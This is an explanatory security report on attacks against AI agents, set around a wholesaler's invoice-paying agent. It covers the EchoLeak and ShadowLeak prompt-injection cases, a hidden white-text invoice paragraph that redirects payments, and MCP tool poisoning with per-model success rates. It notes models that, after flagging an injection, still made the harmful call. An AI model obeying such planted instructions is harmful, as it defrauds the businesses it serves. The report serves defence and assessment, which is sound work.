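No attacker is known to have used EchoLeak. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded its exploitation as "none", and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed the flaw had affected no customers. In their subtitle, Reddy and Gujral call it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. Thousands of businesses did use the software, but the exploit was a demonstration with no known victims. It is strong evidence that such a chain can work in a commercial product with several layers of protection, but it doesn't show how often criminals try one.

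Most of the barriers the researchers bypassed were ordinary web code that a vendor can repair: a link filter, a list of approved image sources and a service that fetched addresses too freely. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's recent changes include stripping the unusual links and embedded images from incoming outside content. That blocks this route for leaking data, but emails with well-phrased malicious instructions will still enter the same context as the company's files.

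### Later disclosures

An attack can also send data out without involving the victim's browser. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it had access to a Gmail mailbox and the web. A crafted email contained instructions, invisible to a human reader, that directed the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit an attacker's web address with the data included in it. The agent made the visit from the provider's own servers, so a company that relied on logs from its own machines would probably have missed the attack. Researchers reported the problem in June 2025, and it was fixed in early August. Like EchoLeak, ShadowLeak had no known victims.

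Copilot needed another fix a year after EchoLeak. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a notice of 4 June, describes a flaw that allowed an unauthorised attacker to obtain information over a network. Microsoft attributes it to "command injection", almost the same term it used for EchoLeak. The term could equally describe an attack through a hostile email or a conventional mistake in the software around the model. An assessor should therefore record the vulnerability as a disclosure flaw in a product that reads outsiders' mail, not as a second proven case of prompt injection.

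### What researchers have found on the public web

Companies need to know which attacks their agents are likely to meet, as well as which ones demonstrations have shown to be possible. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web pages for 3,963 telltale phrases. The pages made up about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive. The search found 27,860 candidates, more than half of which were harmless, such as tutorials about prompt injection. After review, 12,075 injections remained, on 9,676 pages across 285 sites.

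That is about eight pages in a million. If the wholesaler's agent opened 10,000 pages a year at random, it would encounter an injection about once every twelve years. But the agent doesn't choose pages at random, and an attacker who wants the wholesaler's money will put his text on a page the agent is likely to check. The search also could find only phrases on its list, such as demands to ignore earlier instructions, and EchoLeak's email succeeded because it avoided such obvious language.

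Site operators placed about 81 percent of the injections in the archive, often in technical headers that visitors never see. Many seem to have been aimed at unwanted bots. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers. In a larger collection of about 15,400 injections, which included material from two other search services, roughly 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content, 3,000 to identify AI visitors and 1,500 to improve someone's reputation. Only 220 of the injections in the archive were in strangers' comments and posts, but these were spread over 81 sites.

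For a post published in April 2026, Google searched the same archive for known injection phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the intent behind them, and then had people review the results. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and attempts to keep AI agents away, one of which lured them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of pages tried to steal data, and several tried to make an assistant delete the files on its user's computer. Google judged most of these to be experiments or pranks and saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. The number of injections it classed as malicious rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but the post gives no absolute number, so the increase could be from 1,000 pages to 1,320 or from 25 to 33. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*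 reports that the security company Forcepoint also found a mixture of harmless and malicious attempts.

Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells products against these attacks, gives a more alarming account. Its *Fooling AI Agents*, from March 2026, describes the technique as "being actively weaponized". The main example is a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI system that reviews advertisements approve it, with tricks ranging from invisible type to commands in several languages. Another site carried text meant to make an agent subscribe its user to a paid plan. Both are clearly attempts to profit. But Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a working ad checker. It also rates severity by what the attacker wanted, so a single hidden instruction to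 delete an agent's database rates as "critical" even if no agent has ever obeyed it.

The article begins with a notice asking AI agents not to follow the commands it reproduces, an example of how security researchers now also write instructions to models into their web pages.

All of these figures count attempts. Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models would comply, and found that smaller models did so up to 8 percent of the time under the least favourable conditions, but those were controlled trials with no victims. A search of web pages can't detect a loss, because the evidence would be in the logs of the company whose agent obeyed. The web searches also don't cover email, through which the wholesaler receives nearly all of its invoices. The lack of confirmed losses in this research is therefore mildly reassuring about the public web, but it provides almost no evidence about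 the safety of the accounts department's mailbox.

### An invoice that asks for new bank details

Suppose an attacker breaks into a supplier's mailbox and uses it to send the wholesaler an invoice. The goods, the amount and the purchase order number are all correct. At the bottom of the PDF, the attacker has added a short paragraph in white text on a white background. It says the supplier has changed banks, gives the new account and asks the wholesaler to update its records before paying.

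A clerk who opened the file would see nothing odd. The agent's tool extracts the text regardless of its colour, so the paragraph enters the context with the rest of the invoice. The paragraph doesn't mention AI or earlier instructions, so a phrase filter is unlikely to catch it. The model may then call the function that changes bank details, with the account number from the invoice as an argument. If the harness checks only that the call is well formed and that the agent's credentials permit it, the change goes through. The agent then schedules the payment as usual, and the money goes to the attacker. Finding EchoLeak required a search through Microsoft's services for a way to get data out, but this attack uses the payment process that the company has already given the agent.

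A hidden paragraph that gives new bank details for a supplier counts as prompt injection only if acting on it would break the agent's standing instructions. If those instructions require the agent to refer every change of bank details to a clerk, the attacker needs persuasive wording or luck to make the model depart from them. If they only ask the agent to keep supplier records up to date, an agent that makes the change is doing what its operator asked, and the attacker has simply lied to it. A model that followed its operator more faithfully would then be easier to defraud, and a perfect detector of prompt injection would find nothing. The assessor should therefore read the standing instructions on bank details before testing any hostile text.

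The case also shows a limit of the comparison with SQL. A database should never run a customer's surname as a command, but an invoice contains requests that the wholesaler should honour, such as to pay within 30 days or quote a reference number. Suppliers sometimes change banks, and a fraudster can send a notice worded exactly like a genuine one. Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would therefore need more than the text to decide which requests to grant.

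An invoice that asks an agent to change a supplier's bank details is not evidence that the supplier wants the change. Criminals were sending false bank details to human clerks long before companies had agents, and a careful clerk checks by phoning the supplier on a number already on file. If the function that changes bank details cannot run until someone has made that call, an invoice alone cannot change them, whatever it contains.

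## Permissions, identities and the systems that act on model output

Malicious instructions in an invoice can make the accounts-payable agent request a payment, but the payment goes through only if the payment system accepts the request. That system checks the agent's credentials and doesn't receive the invoice. The damage a hijacked agent can do therefore depends on the permissions its tools have and on what other programs do with its output.

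### The confused deputy

David C describes a language model as a confused deputy, a term from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy tells a "nearly true" story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler let each user name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare had also given the compiler the right to write to any file in its own directory so that it could keep statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. When one user named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because the compiler had the right to write there.

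The user had no right to change that file. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence for its home directory, and had no way to specify which one it was using. He adds that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare added the licence. A company that reviews security only when code changes would miss such a fault.

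Blocking the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed, while blocking the whole directory would have stopped legitimate uses. Tymshare tried adding a command that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's solution is a capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. A user without a capability for the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler. Hardy had a commercial interest in this remedy because he worked for Key Logic, which built its operating system on capabilities, but his diagnosis of the problem does not depend on the remedy.

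In the wholesaler's case, if the payment function accepts any account number, an outsider can use the text of an invoice to direct a payment made with the wholesaler's authority. A function that accepts only a reference to an approved supplier's record works more like a capability, because an invoice can't introduce a new account. But a model that holds references to a thousand suppliers may still pick the wrong one, whereas the fixed code in Hardy's compiler would always have used the right reference for the right purpose.

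### A procurement agent with broad rights

The procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is invented, but a busy company might make each of the decisions in it. The company grants the agent broad rights to reduce friction, and other agents gradually start relying on its outputs without checking them. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool, then uses carefully worded requests to make the agent change contracts and approve payments, actions an ordinary user could not take.

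The financial system accepts the payments because the agent has permission to approve them. Its log might read "procurement agent, approve payment, £18,000, permitted". Every field would be true, but the entry would not show which tool result came before the approval or who wrote that result.

The scenario does not specify how the attacker gets from the tool to the agent's rights. If the tool only returns text, he has to persuade the model, which may refuse, and his text should be in the agent's stored context. If the tool runs where it can access the agent's keys, he can copy a key and call the financial system himself. An investigator who read only the agent's conversations would then find no trace of those calls. The guidance warns that a thief with an agent's key bypasses the agent's behavioural guardrails, and that static keys and keys shared by several agents are easier to steal.

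In another of the guidance's scenarios, an agent that installs software patches has write access across the file system. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to. As at Tymshare, the system checks the deputy's rights but not those of the person making the request.

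### Three ways to give an agent its rights

Designers can attach an identity to a user, an agent or a single task, according to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026). In practice, an agent often shares a program's account or uses an employee's access rights, and a few designs issue new rights for each task. The choice affects both the damage an attack can do and the investigation afterwards.

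| Source of the agent's rights | What a hijacked agent can reach | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | Everything the account can reach, until someone changes its key or permissions | The account's name, whichever program used it |
| An employee's delegated rights | Whatever she delegated, up to everything she can do herself | Her name alone, or her name and the agent's |
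| Short-lived rights for one task | Only the actions and records that the task covers, until the rights expire | The agent, the person it acts for and the task |

A service account is a login for a program. Darapaneni and colleagues say that at most companies, developers embed long-lived credentials for these and other non-human identities in configuration files, and nobody reviews the identities' standing permissions. These habits are more dangerous with an agent because it chooses its actions as it runs, based on inputs its developer never saw. If the wholesaler's agent shares an account with a reporting script, an investigator can't tell from the account name which of them changed a supplier's record. Giving the agent a separate account would solve that problem but wouldn't limit what the agent can do.

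Employees usually delegate rights through OAuth, a standard that lets an application access a person's account in another application without her password. She approves the request on a consent screen, and the application receives an access token, a temporary credential for using the account. It may also receive a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens when the old ones expire, so the access can last long after she has forgotten granting it.

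When an agent uses the access rights of a wholesaler's clerk, what the log shows depends on how the application uses those rights. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes impersonation, in which outside services can't tell the agent from the user, from acting "on behalf of" the user, in which the token names both. After a fraudulent payment, that difference could determine whether the wholesaler suspects the clerk or the agent.

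Delegation is an awkward fit for the accounts-payable agent. Each task starts when an email arrives, often when no employee has asked for anything, so the agent would need someone's standing consent. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a flow called CIBA that avoids the need for standing consent. The agent sends a request to the company's identity provider, the provider sends a prompt to an employee's registered device, and the agent gets a token only after she approves. But with several hundred invoices a week, she may soon start approving prompts without reading them.

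Darapaneni and colleagues propose granting rights for each task through a token that names the person, the task, the permitted tools and destinations, a budget and an expiry time. The wholesaler's agent might receive the right to pay one supplier up to £8,400 against one purchase order within ten minutes. A hostile invoice could then misdirect at most that one payment, and could not misdirect it if the token also fixed the destination account.

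*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that the unresolved problem is how to turn a task in ordinary language, and the chain of decisions that follows, into limits a computer can enforce, rather than which token format to use. For a routine invoice, ordinary code can set the permitted supplier and amount by copying them from the purchase order. For a part-delivery or a disputed credit note, the right amount may be unknown until the agent has done its work, and such cases are the main reason for having an agent. Some systems in the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) choose a token's permissions by how closely they match the task in meaning. If the task description included text from the invoice, the supplier could influence the agent's permissions.

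When one agent passes work to another, the rights it passes on also need to be limited to what that work requires. Existing tokens can record that a clerk authorised a coordinating agent, which called a reading agent, which called a tool. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording this chain does not reduce the authority at each step. The reading agent may still hold the clerk's right to make payments, even though it only needs to open a PDF.

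Another precaution is to keep credentials where the model can't read them. In the vault design that *AI Identity* describes, a separate service stores the credentials and gives callers only handles, which are references that are useless by themselves. A hijacked agent then can't email the payment credentials to an attacker, but it can still use the service to make a payment. The vault also holds many credentials in one place, which makes it worth attacking.

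### Permission checked once

Some programs check once whether an agent may use a function, then store the answer and reuse it. This saves time when an agent makes hundreds of calls, but the stored answer can become wrong.

In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. The company adds an outside scheduling component without thoroughly reviewing its permissions, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component. Because the agent relies on cached decisions, the attacker can invoke sensitive account functions that should require a check for every request. Weak separation between systems then lets the attacker reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

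The same thing could happen at the wholesaler without any compromised component. At 9:00 the harness checks whether the agent may pay a certain supplier, and stores the answer "yes". At 9:20 the supplier phones to say that a criminal is using its mailbox, and a clerk blocks further payments. At 9:40 the agent pays an invoice from that mailbox, relying on the 9:00 answer. The harness could have prevented this by checking again immediately before the payment, or by discarding stored answers after five minutes, which would have forced a new check at 9:40.

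Even a fresh check can be too narrow if it considers each request alone, because it will permit both a change of bank details and the payment that follows it. *Bounded Agents* notes that standard delegation tokens don't restrict combinations of permitted operations or account for what the agent has already done. To check the two requests together, the payment system would need a record of when the bank details last changed and who confirmed the change.

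### Excessive agency

An agent has excessive agency when it has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task requires. The wholesaler's agent could have an excess of all three.

An agent that pays invoices does not need a function for changing bank details. A clerk could make the occasional change, and without the function no text could make the agent call it. The agent does need to read mail, but only in the accounts department's inbox. Permission to read every mailbox in the company would also expose salary discussions and contract negotiations. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give similar examples, such as a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

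The agent would have too much autonomy if it could schedule a £60,000 payment before anyone had looked at it. The function and the permission might still be appropriate, since large invoices can be genuine, and the wholesaler might reasonably let the agent pay a £60 invoice alone. Requiring a clerk to approve the large payment would leave the mail permission unchanged, so an assessor has to examine each kind of excess separately.

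The guidance tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which seems to rule out the wholesaler's agent. But it also recommends human approval and agreement between several agents for "high stakes actions", which implies that some agents will take part in them. The second recommendation is easier to apply to a payment system, because the agent can prepare a large payment while a person decides whether to release it.

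### When another program runs the output

Even a model with no tools can cause harm if another program executes its output. Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 flaws across 11 frameworks that let attackers run their own code on someone else's machine (remote code execution). Many such flaws are old software mistakes that a model gives attackers a new way to reach.

Suppose the wholesaler has a component that turns a clerk's question into a database query. The clerk asks how much the company owes one supplier, and the component reads the notes in that supplier's record for background. A hostile note might lead the model to write a query that also returns other suppliers' bank details, or one that deletes records. Parameterised queries don't prevent this, because they protect the structure of a command written by a programmer, and here the model writes the whole command. The database can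 still reject either query if the component's account has permission only to read the invoice table.

Generated code is riskier than a generated query because a general-purpose program can do more. An agent might write a short Python script to add up a 300-line invoice. If the harness runs the script on its own machine with its own permissions, an attacker who has influenced the code could use it to read the harness's keys and send them over the network. In an isolated environment with no keys or network connection, the same script could do little harm beyond returning a wrong total.

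Shell commands, which give instructions to the operating system, can be dangerous even when the model makes no mistakes. For example, the harness might convert an attachment to text by inserting its file name into a command. The sender chooses that name and can include characters that end one command and start another. If the model copies the name accurately, the shell may run part of it as a new command. Programmers avoid this by passing the name to the conversion program as a separate argument, without using a shell.

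Dehghantanha also lists path traversal, in which a crafted file name leads outside the intended folder, and server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server fetch an address that the attacker may not be able to reach directly. Checking an argument's type catches neither attack, because a dangerous file name or web address is still valid text. The receiving program has to check where the name or address leads.

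Links and images in a model's answer can send data out once the answer is displayed. In EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an attacker's email could cause the answer to include an image address containing company data, which was sent out when the employee's browser requested the image. If the program displaying the answer had not loaded images, the email could still have corrupted the answer, but the data would not have been sent out automatically.

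### Salesloft Drift

In August 2025 an attacker stole data from hundreds of companies through Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for business websites. Many businesses had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept customer records and support cases.

Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the company's account of the attack, based on an investigation by the security firm Mandiant. Between March and June 2025, the attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and downloaded material from several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows. The attacker then entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and took the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations. From 8 to 18 August, the attacker used these tokens to export data from the customers' Salesforce systems. Salesloft concluded that the attacker was mainly looking for more credentials,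 such as AWS keys and passwords.

SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains why a break-in at the vendor exposed so many of its customers. Salesloft stored the tokens for connecting to customers' Salesforce systems, so anyone who controlled its environment could enter those systems too. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

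Salesloft at first said that the problem did not affect customers without the Salesforce integration. Larsen, Lin and colleagues later reported in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025) that the attacker had also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft then advised customers to treat every Drift integration, not just the one with Salesforce, as potentially compromised.

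Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a timeline of the attack. The attacker logged in on 12 August with the integration's credential and spent several days studying the system. On 17 August the attacker exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs, but it began its response only on 23 August, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it. It found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them, and it saw no suspicious use of them.

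The logins were valid, so investigators needed other clues. Salesloft published the IP addresses that Drift normally used and told customers to treat any successful Drift connection from another address as suspicious. This worked because the attacker used other machines, but queries sent from Drift's own servers would have come from an address that looked normal.

None of these accounts describes the model as playing any part in the theft. The attacker could use the integration's stored access without deceiving the chatbot, so a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have prevented the theft.

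### Vercel and Context.ai

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other businesses, disclosed a breach in April 2026 that began with Context.ai's AI Office Suite, a consumer product that Vercel had not bought. The product's agents built documents and could act in the user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's settings appear to have let that grant take effect in its company Google Workspace.

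Context.ai detected and stopped an intrusion into its AWS environment in March. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer and closed the environment. It learned only in April, after receiving information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens. Closing the environment would not by itself have cancelled tokens the intruder had already copied.

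The attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached Vercel's internal systems (Vercel, 2026). There the attacker read customers' environment variables, which are settings that a program loads when it runs, often including keys. Vercel calls the exposed variables "non-sensitive", meaning only that customers had not marked them as sensitive. It told customers to replace any keys or passwords among them. Vercel found no tampering with the software packages it publishes and closed the incident on 16 October 2026.

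Vercel's statement traces the incident to Context.ai's compromise, while Context.ai's points to the permissions that Vercel's employee granted and Vercel's settings allowed. These explanations are compatible, since the stolen token was useful only because of its broad permissions. Trend Micro traces the breach further back, to password-stealing malware at Context.ai in about February 2026. Neither company's statement mentions this malware.

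Here too, neither company describes a model as playing any part in the attack. The agent feature mattered because it gave the employee a reason to grant the access. After that, the attacker needed only the stored token, whether or not an agent ever used it.

The wholesaler's list of 16 outsider paths does not include stolen tokens, because a token thief writes nothing for the agent to read. If a vendor hosts the accounts-payable agent, the assessor should record which of the wholesaler's tokens the vendor stores, what each permits, and whether the wholesaler can cancel them without the vendor's help.

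## Tools, packages and models supplied by others

Context.ai exposed its users by storing tokens that an intruder could copy. Suppliers also provide the parts a company uses to build an agent, and they can change most of those parts after the company has approved them. The wholesaler rents the model for its accounts-payable agent, and it downloaded or connected most of the other parts.

| Component | What it is | Who can change it after approval |
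|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model, usually on the provider's servers | The provider, unless the company has asked for a fixed version |
| Tool server | A program that offers tools to agents | Its operator at any time, or its publisher at the next update if the company runs its own copy |
| Skill | A folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for one kind of task | Its author, and anyone else who can write to the place the agent loads it from |
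| Software package | Code that other programs reuse | Its publisher, or a thief with the publisher's password, at the next update |
| Training data | The text from which the model learned | Nobody for a finished model, but anyone who publishes on the web may influence the next one |

An attacker can use these routes without access to the wholesaler. *When the Manual Lies* (2026), a benchmark of attacks through tools, assumes only that the attacker can publish a tool in a public registry or break into an open-source project's repository. In *AGENTAO*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) group plugins, skills, tool servers and sub-agents as one supply-chain risk, because any of them can let an agent do more than its user expected. Skills combine two of the problems below, because their instructions enter the context and their scripts run as code.

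### How a tool's description steers the model

Suppose the wholesaler connects a currency converter so that the agent can handle foreign invoices. The converter runs on an outside company's tool server and uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. At the start of a session, the harness requests a list of tools from the server. The server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a specification of its arguments, and the harness copies all of this into the context.

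The model reads every tool's description before each output, including those of tools it never calls, because it uses the descriptions to select a tool. If a currency converter's description contains a sentence about how to make payments, that sentence is in the context even when the agent pays a domestic supplier and has no currency to convert.

The converter adds a source and an action to the wholesaler's inventory, because its operator both writes text that the model reads and receives data with each call.

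Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) first demonstrated this attack, which the company named tool poisoning. Its researchers connected the coding assistant Cursor to a tool described as adding two numbers. The tool's description also included instructions for the model to read a credentials file and a private key, and to pass their contents along in an extra argument. Cursor did so. It asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation window hid most of the call's contents.

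In a second experiment, the researchers connected the malicious server alongside a trusted one that could send email. The adding tool's description claimed that emails had to go to a different address for technical reasons. When the user asked Cursor to email a named person, it sent the email to the attacker. The attack didn't require the adding tool to run, so a log of tool calls could show only the trusted email tool. Invariant Labs, which sells protection against such attacks, gave no success rate, but the experiments showed that text from one server can change how an agent uses another server's tool.

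### Current success rates

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, provide the broadest recent measurement. In July 2026 they tested 18 models in 12 configurations, 11 of which used a framework, a library that developers use to build a harness. They ran each pairing of model and configuration through 45 attack scenarios. The agent had a planted secret in its files and received a harmless request while connected to one legitimate server and one malicious server. A separate web server recorded any contact from the agent.

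Attacks succeeded, by a fairly broad definition, in 22.9 percent of the runs that gave a verdict. The recording server received a request in about 8 percent of valid runs and the secret in just under 3 percent. Most of the other successes were calls to the attacker's own tools, which in this experiment logged the call and sent nothing further. A real attacker would receive whatever such a call contained, so the 3 percent figure understates the danger. Some successes were only reads of a planted file, which makes 22.9 percent too high an estimate of theft.

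The choice of model made the largest difference:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Nine of the twelve configurations had overall rates between 23.4 and 26.1 percent, and none of the twelve deliberately checked descriptions for hostile instructions. The Pydantic AI framework did better by accident because it refuses to load two tools with the same name, which blocked the scenarios where the attacker had copied a legitimate tool's name.

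The low rates at the top of the table are encouraging, but the scenarios came from published techniques, so the newer models may have seen similar attacks in training. Recognising an attack also doesn't always prevent it. In four of Claude Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model described the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

Shaikh and Montaruli also ran the whole experiment twice. The overall rate differed by only 0.1 percentage points between the runs, and 93.5 percent of individual results were the same. These figures imply that roughly 85 percent of the attacks that worked in one run also worked in the other. An attacker who finds a description that works against a particular model and harness can therefore expect it to keep working, even though the model's output involves randomness. The attacker also gets a new attempt with every task, because the description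 is in the context each time.

Attackers can automate the search for such a description. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-ITP*, had one model write candidate descriptions, a second check whether they looked malicious, and a third test whether they worked. The goal was to make an agent misuse a powerful tool from a legitimate server without calling the poisoned tool. Against GPT-3.5-turbo, handwritten descriptions succeeded in 48.2 percent of cases and the automated ones in 84.2 percent. That model is several years old, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones. The results for the Qwen3 models are more useful, and they show that step-by-step reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model more resistant to the attack. The 32-billion-parameter version followed the hidden instructions in 28.8 percent of cases without reasoning and 69.9 percent with it.

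Li and colleagues point out that older injection texts worked much less well in tool descriptions than in tool results, even though a description sits near the company's own instructions in the context. An attacker has to write text specifically for descriptions, as their program does.

### Who should check the descriptions

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of weaknesses of this kind to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of MCP's software kit said that the host application should review tool calls. LangChain, the most popular framework in the study, replied that its library was meant to pass on descriptions unchanged. Microsoft said of its AutoGen framework that an attacker would already have to control the server, and that its documentation describes servers as trusted.

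Microsoft's argument is partly right. A company that runs a stranger's server on its own computer gives the stranger's code whatever access that computer allows, and checking the tool's description will not help if the code is malicious. The argument is weaker for a remote server. The wholesaler trusts the converter's operator to supply exchange rates, which requires much less trust than letting it direct payments, but nothing in MCP limits the description to currency once it is in the model's context.

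Checking tool descriptions automatically helps only a little. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looks for commands, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, mostly because they mentioned another tool by name, as good documentation often does.

### Descriptions that change after review

A clerk or an engineer can read the converter's description before connecting it. But the server sends the description again in later sessions, and its operator can change it. Invariant Labs calls this a rug pull. The operator could keep the description harmless through a month of testing and add one sentence about payments in the second month, without any change to the wholesaler's software.

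The harness can detect the change if it stores a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, when someone approves the description. Changing even one character produces a different hash, and the harness can then refuse the tool until someone has read the new version. None of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined compares descriptions in this way. The check also can't detect when the operator of a remote server changes the tool's program but not its description.

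### Descriptions written to win selection

An attacker can also influence the model's choice of tool with a description that contains no instructions. If two tools are listed for looking up a supplier's bank account, the model chooses between them largely by the descriptions their publishers wrote. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and recommend a standard format that avoids persuasive language. They also warn of "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a tool under a legitimate name or a very similar one.

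*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) measured the effect for tools that web pages offer to visiting agents, using three models and four tasks. An attack with a long description got the models to call the malicious tool in 36 percent of runs on average, and one with a plausible name did so in 39 percent. Results varied widely by model, with the long description succeeding in 72 percent of runs on one model and none on another. An attack that only labelled the tool as read-only succeeded in 6 percent of runs. Agents still completed about 85 percent of their tasks under the long-description attack, so a user would often have received the expected result and had no reason to investigate.

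A prompt-injection filter has nothing to detect in a description that calls its tool the best, because such a claim is ordinary advertising. The wholesaler can spare its agent from choosing between competing tools by giving it only one approved tool for each job.

### A malicious server in real use

In September 2025 the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The server, a package named postmark-mcp on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code, let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial mail service. Its publisher had copied Postmark's code and published it under the same name. Fifteen versions worked as users expected, but version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the publisher controlled.

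Postmark's *Security Alert* confirmed that the company had no connection with the package and had not published its own server on npm. Users who searched the registry for Postmark's server by name would therefore have found only the impostor. The publisher deleted the package after Koi contacted him, but this did not remove copies already installed.

The number of emails he obtained is uncertain. Koi offered a guess of 3,000 to 15,000 a day, based on 1,500 downloads a week and assuming that a fifth were in active use at 300 different organisations, each sending 10 to 50 emails a day. The Hacker News gave a total of 1,643 downloads. Download counts are a poor measure of victims, since one company may download a package many times and automated systems download packages that nobody uses. The Hacker News also reported that the publisher uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious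 version on 17 September. If these dates are right, users had two days to come to trust the package, although Koi described months of reliable service.

The agent called the email tool correctly, with the right recipient and text, and the tool then added the extra recipient. Because the theft did not depend on deceiving a model, even the most resistant model in Shaikh and Montaruli's table would not have prevented it. If the wholesaler's agent had used this server, the server's publisher would have received every message the agent sent to suppliers, and the agent's own records would have looked normal.

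OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws and malware, describes another impostor, an npm package that used the name of the official MCP server for the Postgres database without its official prefix. The package's code ran during installation and sent out the computer's name and other details. A company that installed it for a trial would have been exposed before any agent used the tool.

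### Package names that models invent

Impostor packages usually depend on a person choosing the wrong name. Language models create another opening by recommending plausible-sounding packages that don't exist. In an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting, an attacker can ask models for code, note the nonexistent packages in the output and register malicious packages under those names. Any developer or agent that installs one then runs the attacker's code.

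The accounts-payable agent could run into this problem when it writes a Python script to add up a long invoice. If the script needs a package and the harness lets the agent install it, no person sees the package's name first. Anyone with an email address can publish on the main registries, npm and its Python equivalent PyPI, and neither reviews a first upload.

An early test suggested that packages registered under names invented by models could attract many downloads. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes how the researcher Bar Lanyado put 2,500 programming questions to several models. The answers repeatedly included "huggingface-cli", a mistake for a real package with a slightly different name. Lanyado registered a harmless package under the mistaken name and recorded 30,000 downloads in three months. The count doesn't separate downloads prompted by models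 from those caused by people's own mistakes or automated copying.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) was the first large study of packages that models invent. The researchers gave 16 models roughly 40,000 programming questions, half from Stack Overflow and half written by a model, and collected 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. They checked each recommended package against lists of real ones. On average, 5.2 percent of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7 percent for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59 percent. The models invented 205,474 different package names in total.

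If the invented names were random, an attacker could do little with them, because he couldn't predict which would come up next. To see whether the names recur, the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced invented names and ran each one ten more times. Socket, a company that sells software supply-chain security, reports that 43 percent of the invented names appeared in all ten runs. By comparison, a name with a 90 percent chance of appearing in each independent run would appear in all ten only about 35 percent of the time. A model therefore repeats a large share of its invented names almost every time, and an attacker who sees one once knows which name to register.

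Models still invent package names when the randomness is removed from sampling. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small. With ordinary sampling, 24.7 percent of the Python packages they named did not exist. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, lowered this only to 19.3 percent, so most of the invented names are evidently not caused by random sampling. Retrieval lowered the rate more, to 11.5 percent.

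Larger recent models invent fewer package names. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and checked the recommended packages against the live registries. Between 3.6 percent (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0 percent (GPT-5.4-mini) of them did not exist. The only open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no longer far behind, at 4.8 percent. These rates are close to those of commercial models in 2024, so two years of progress in programming ability had barely reduced the problem. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so a malicious package registered under one of those names could reach customers of several providers.

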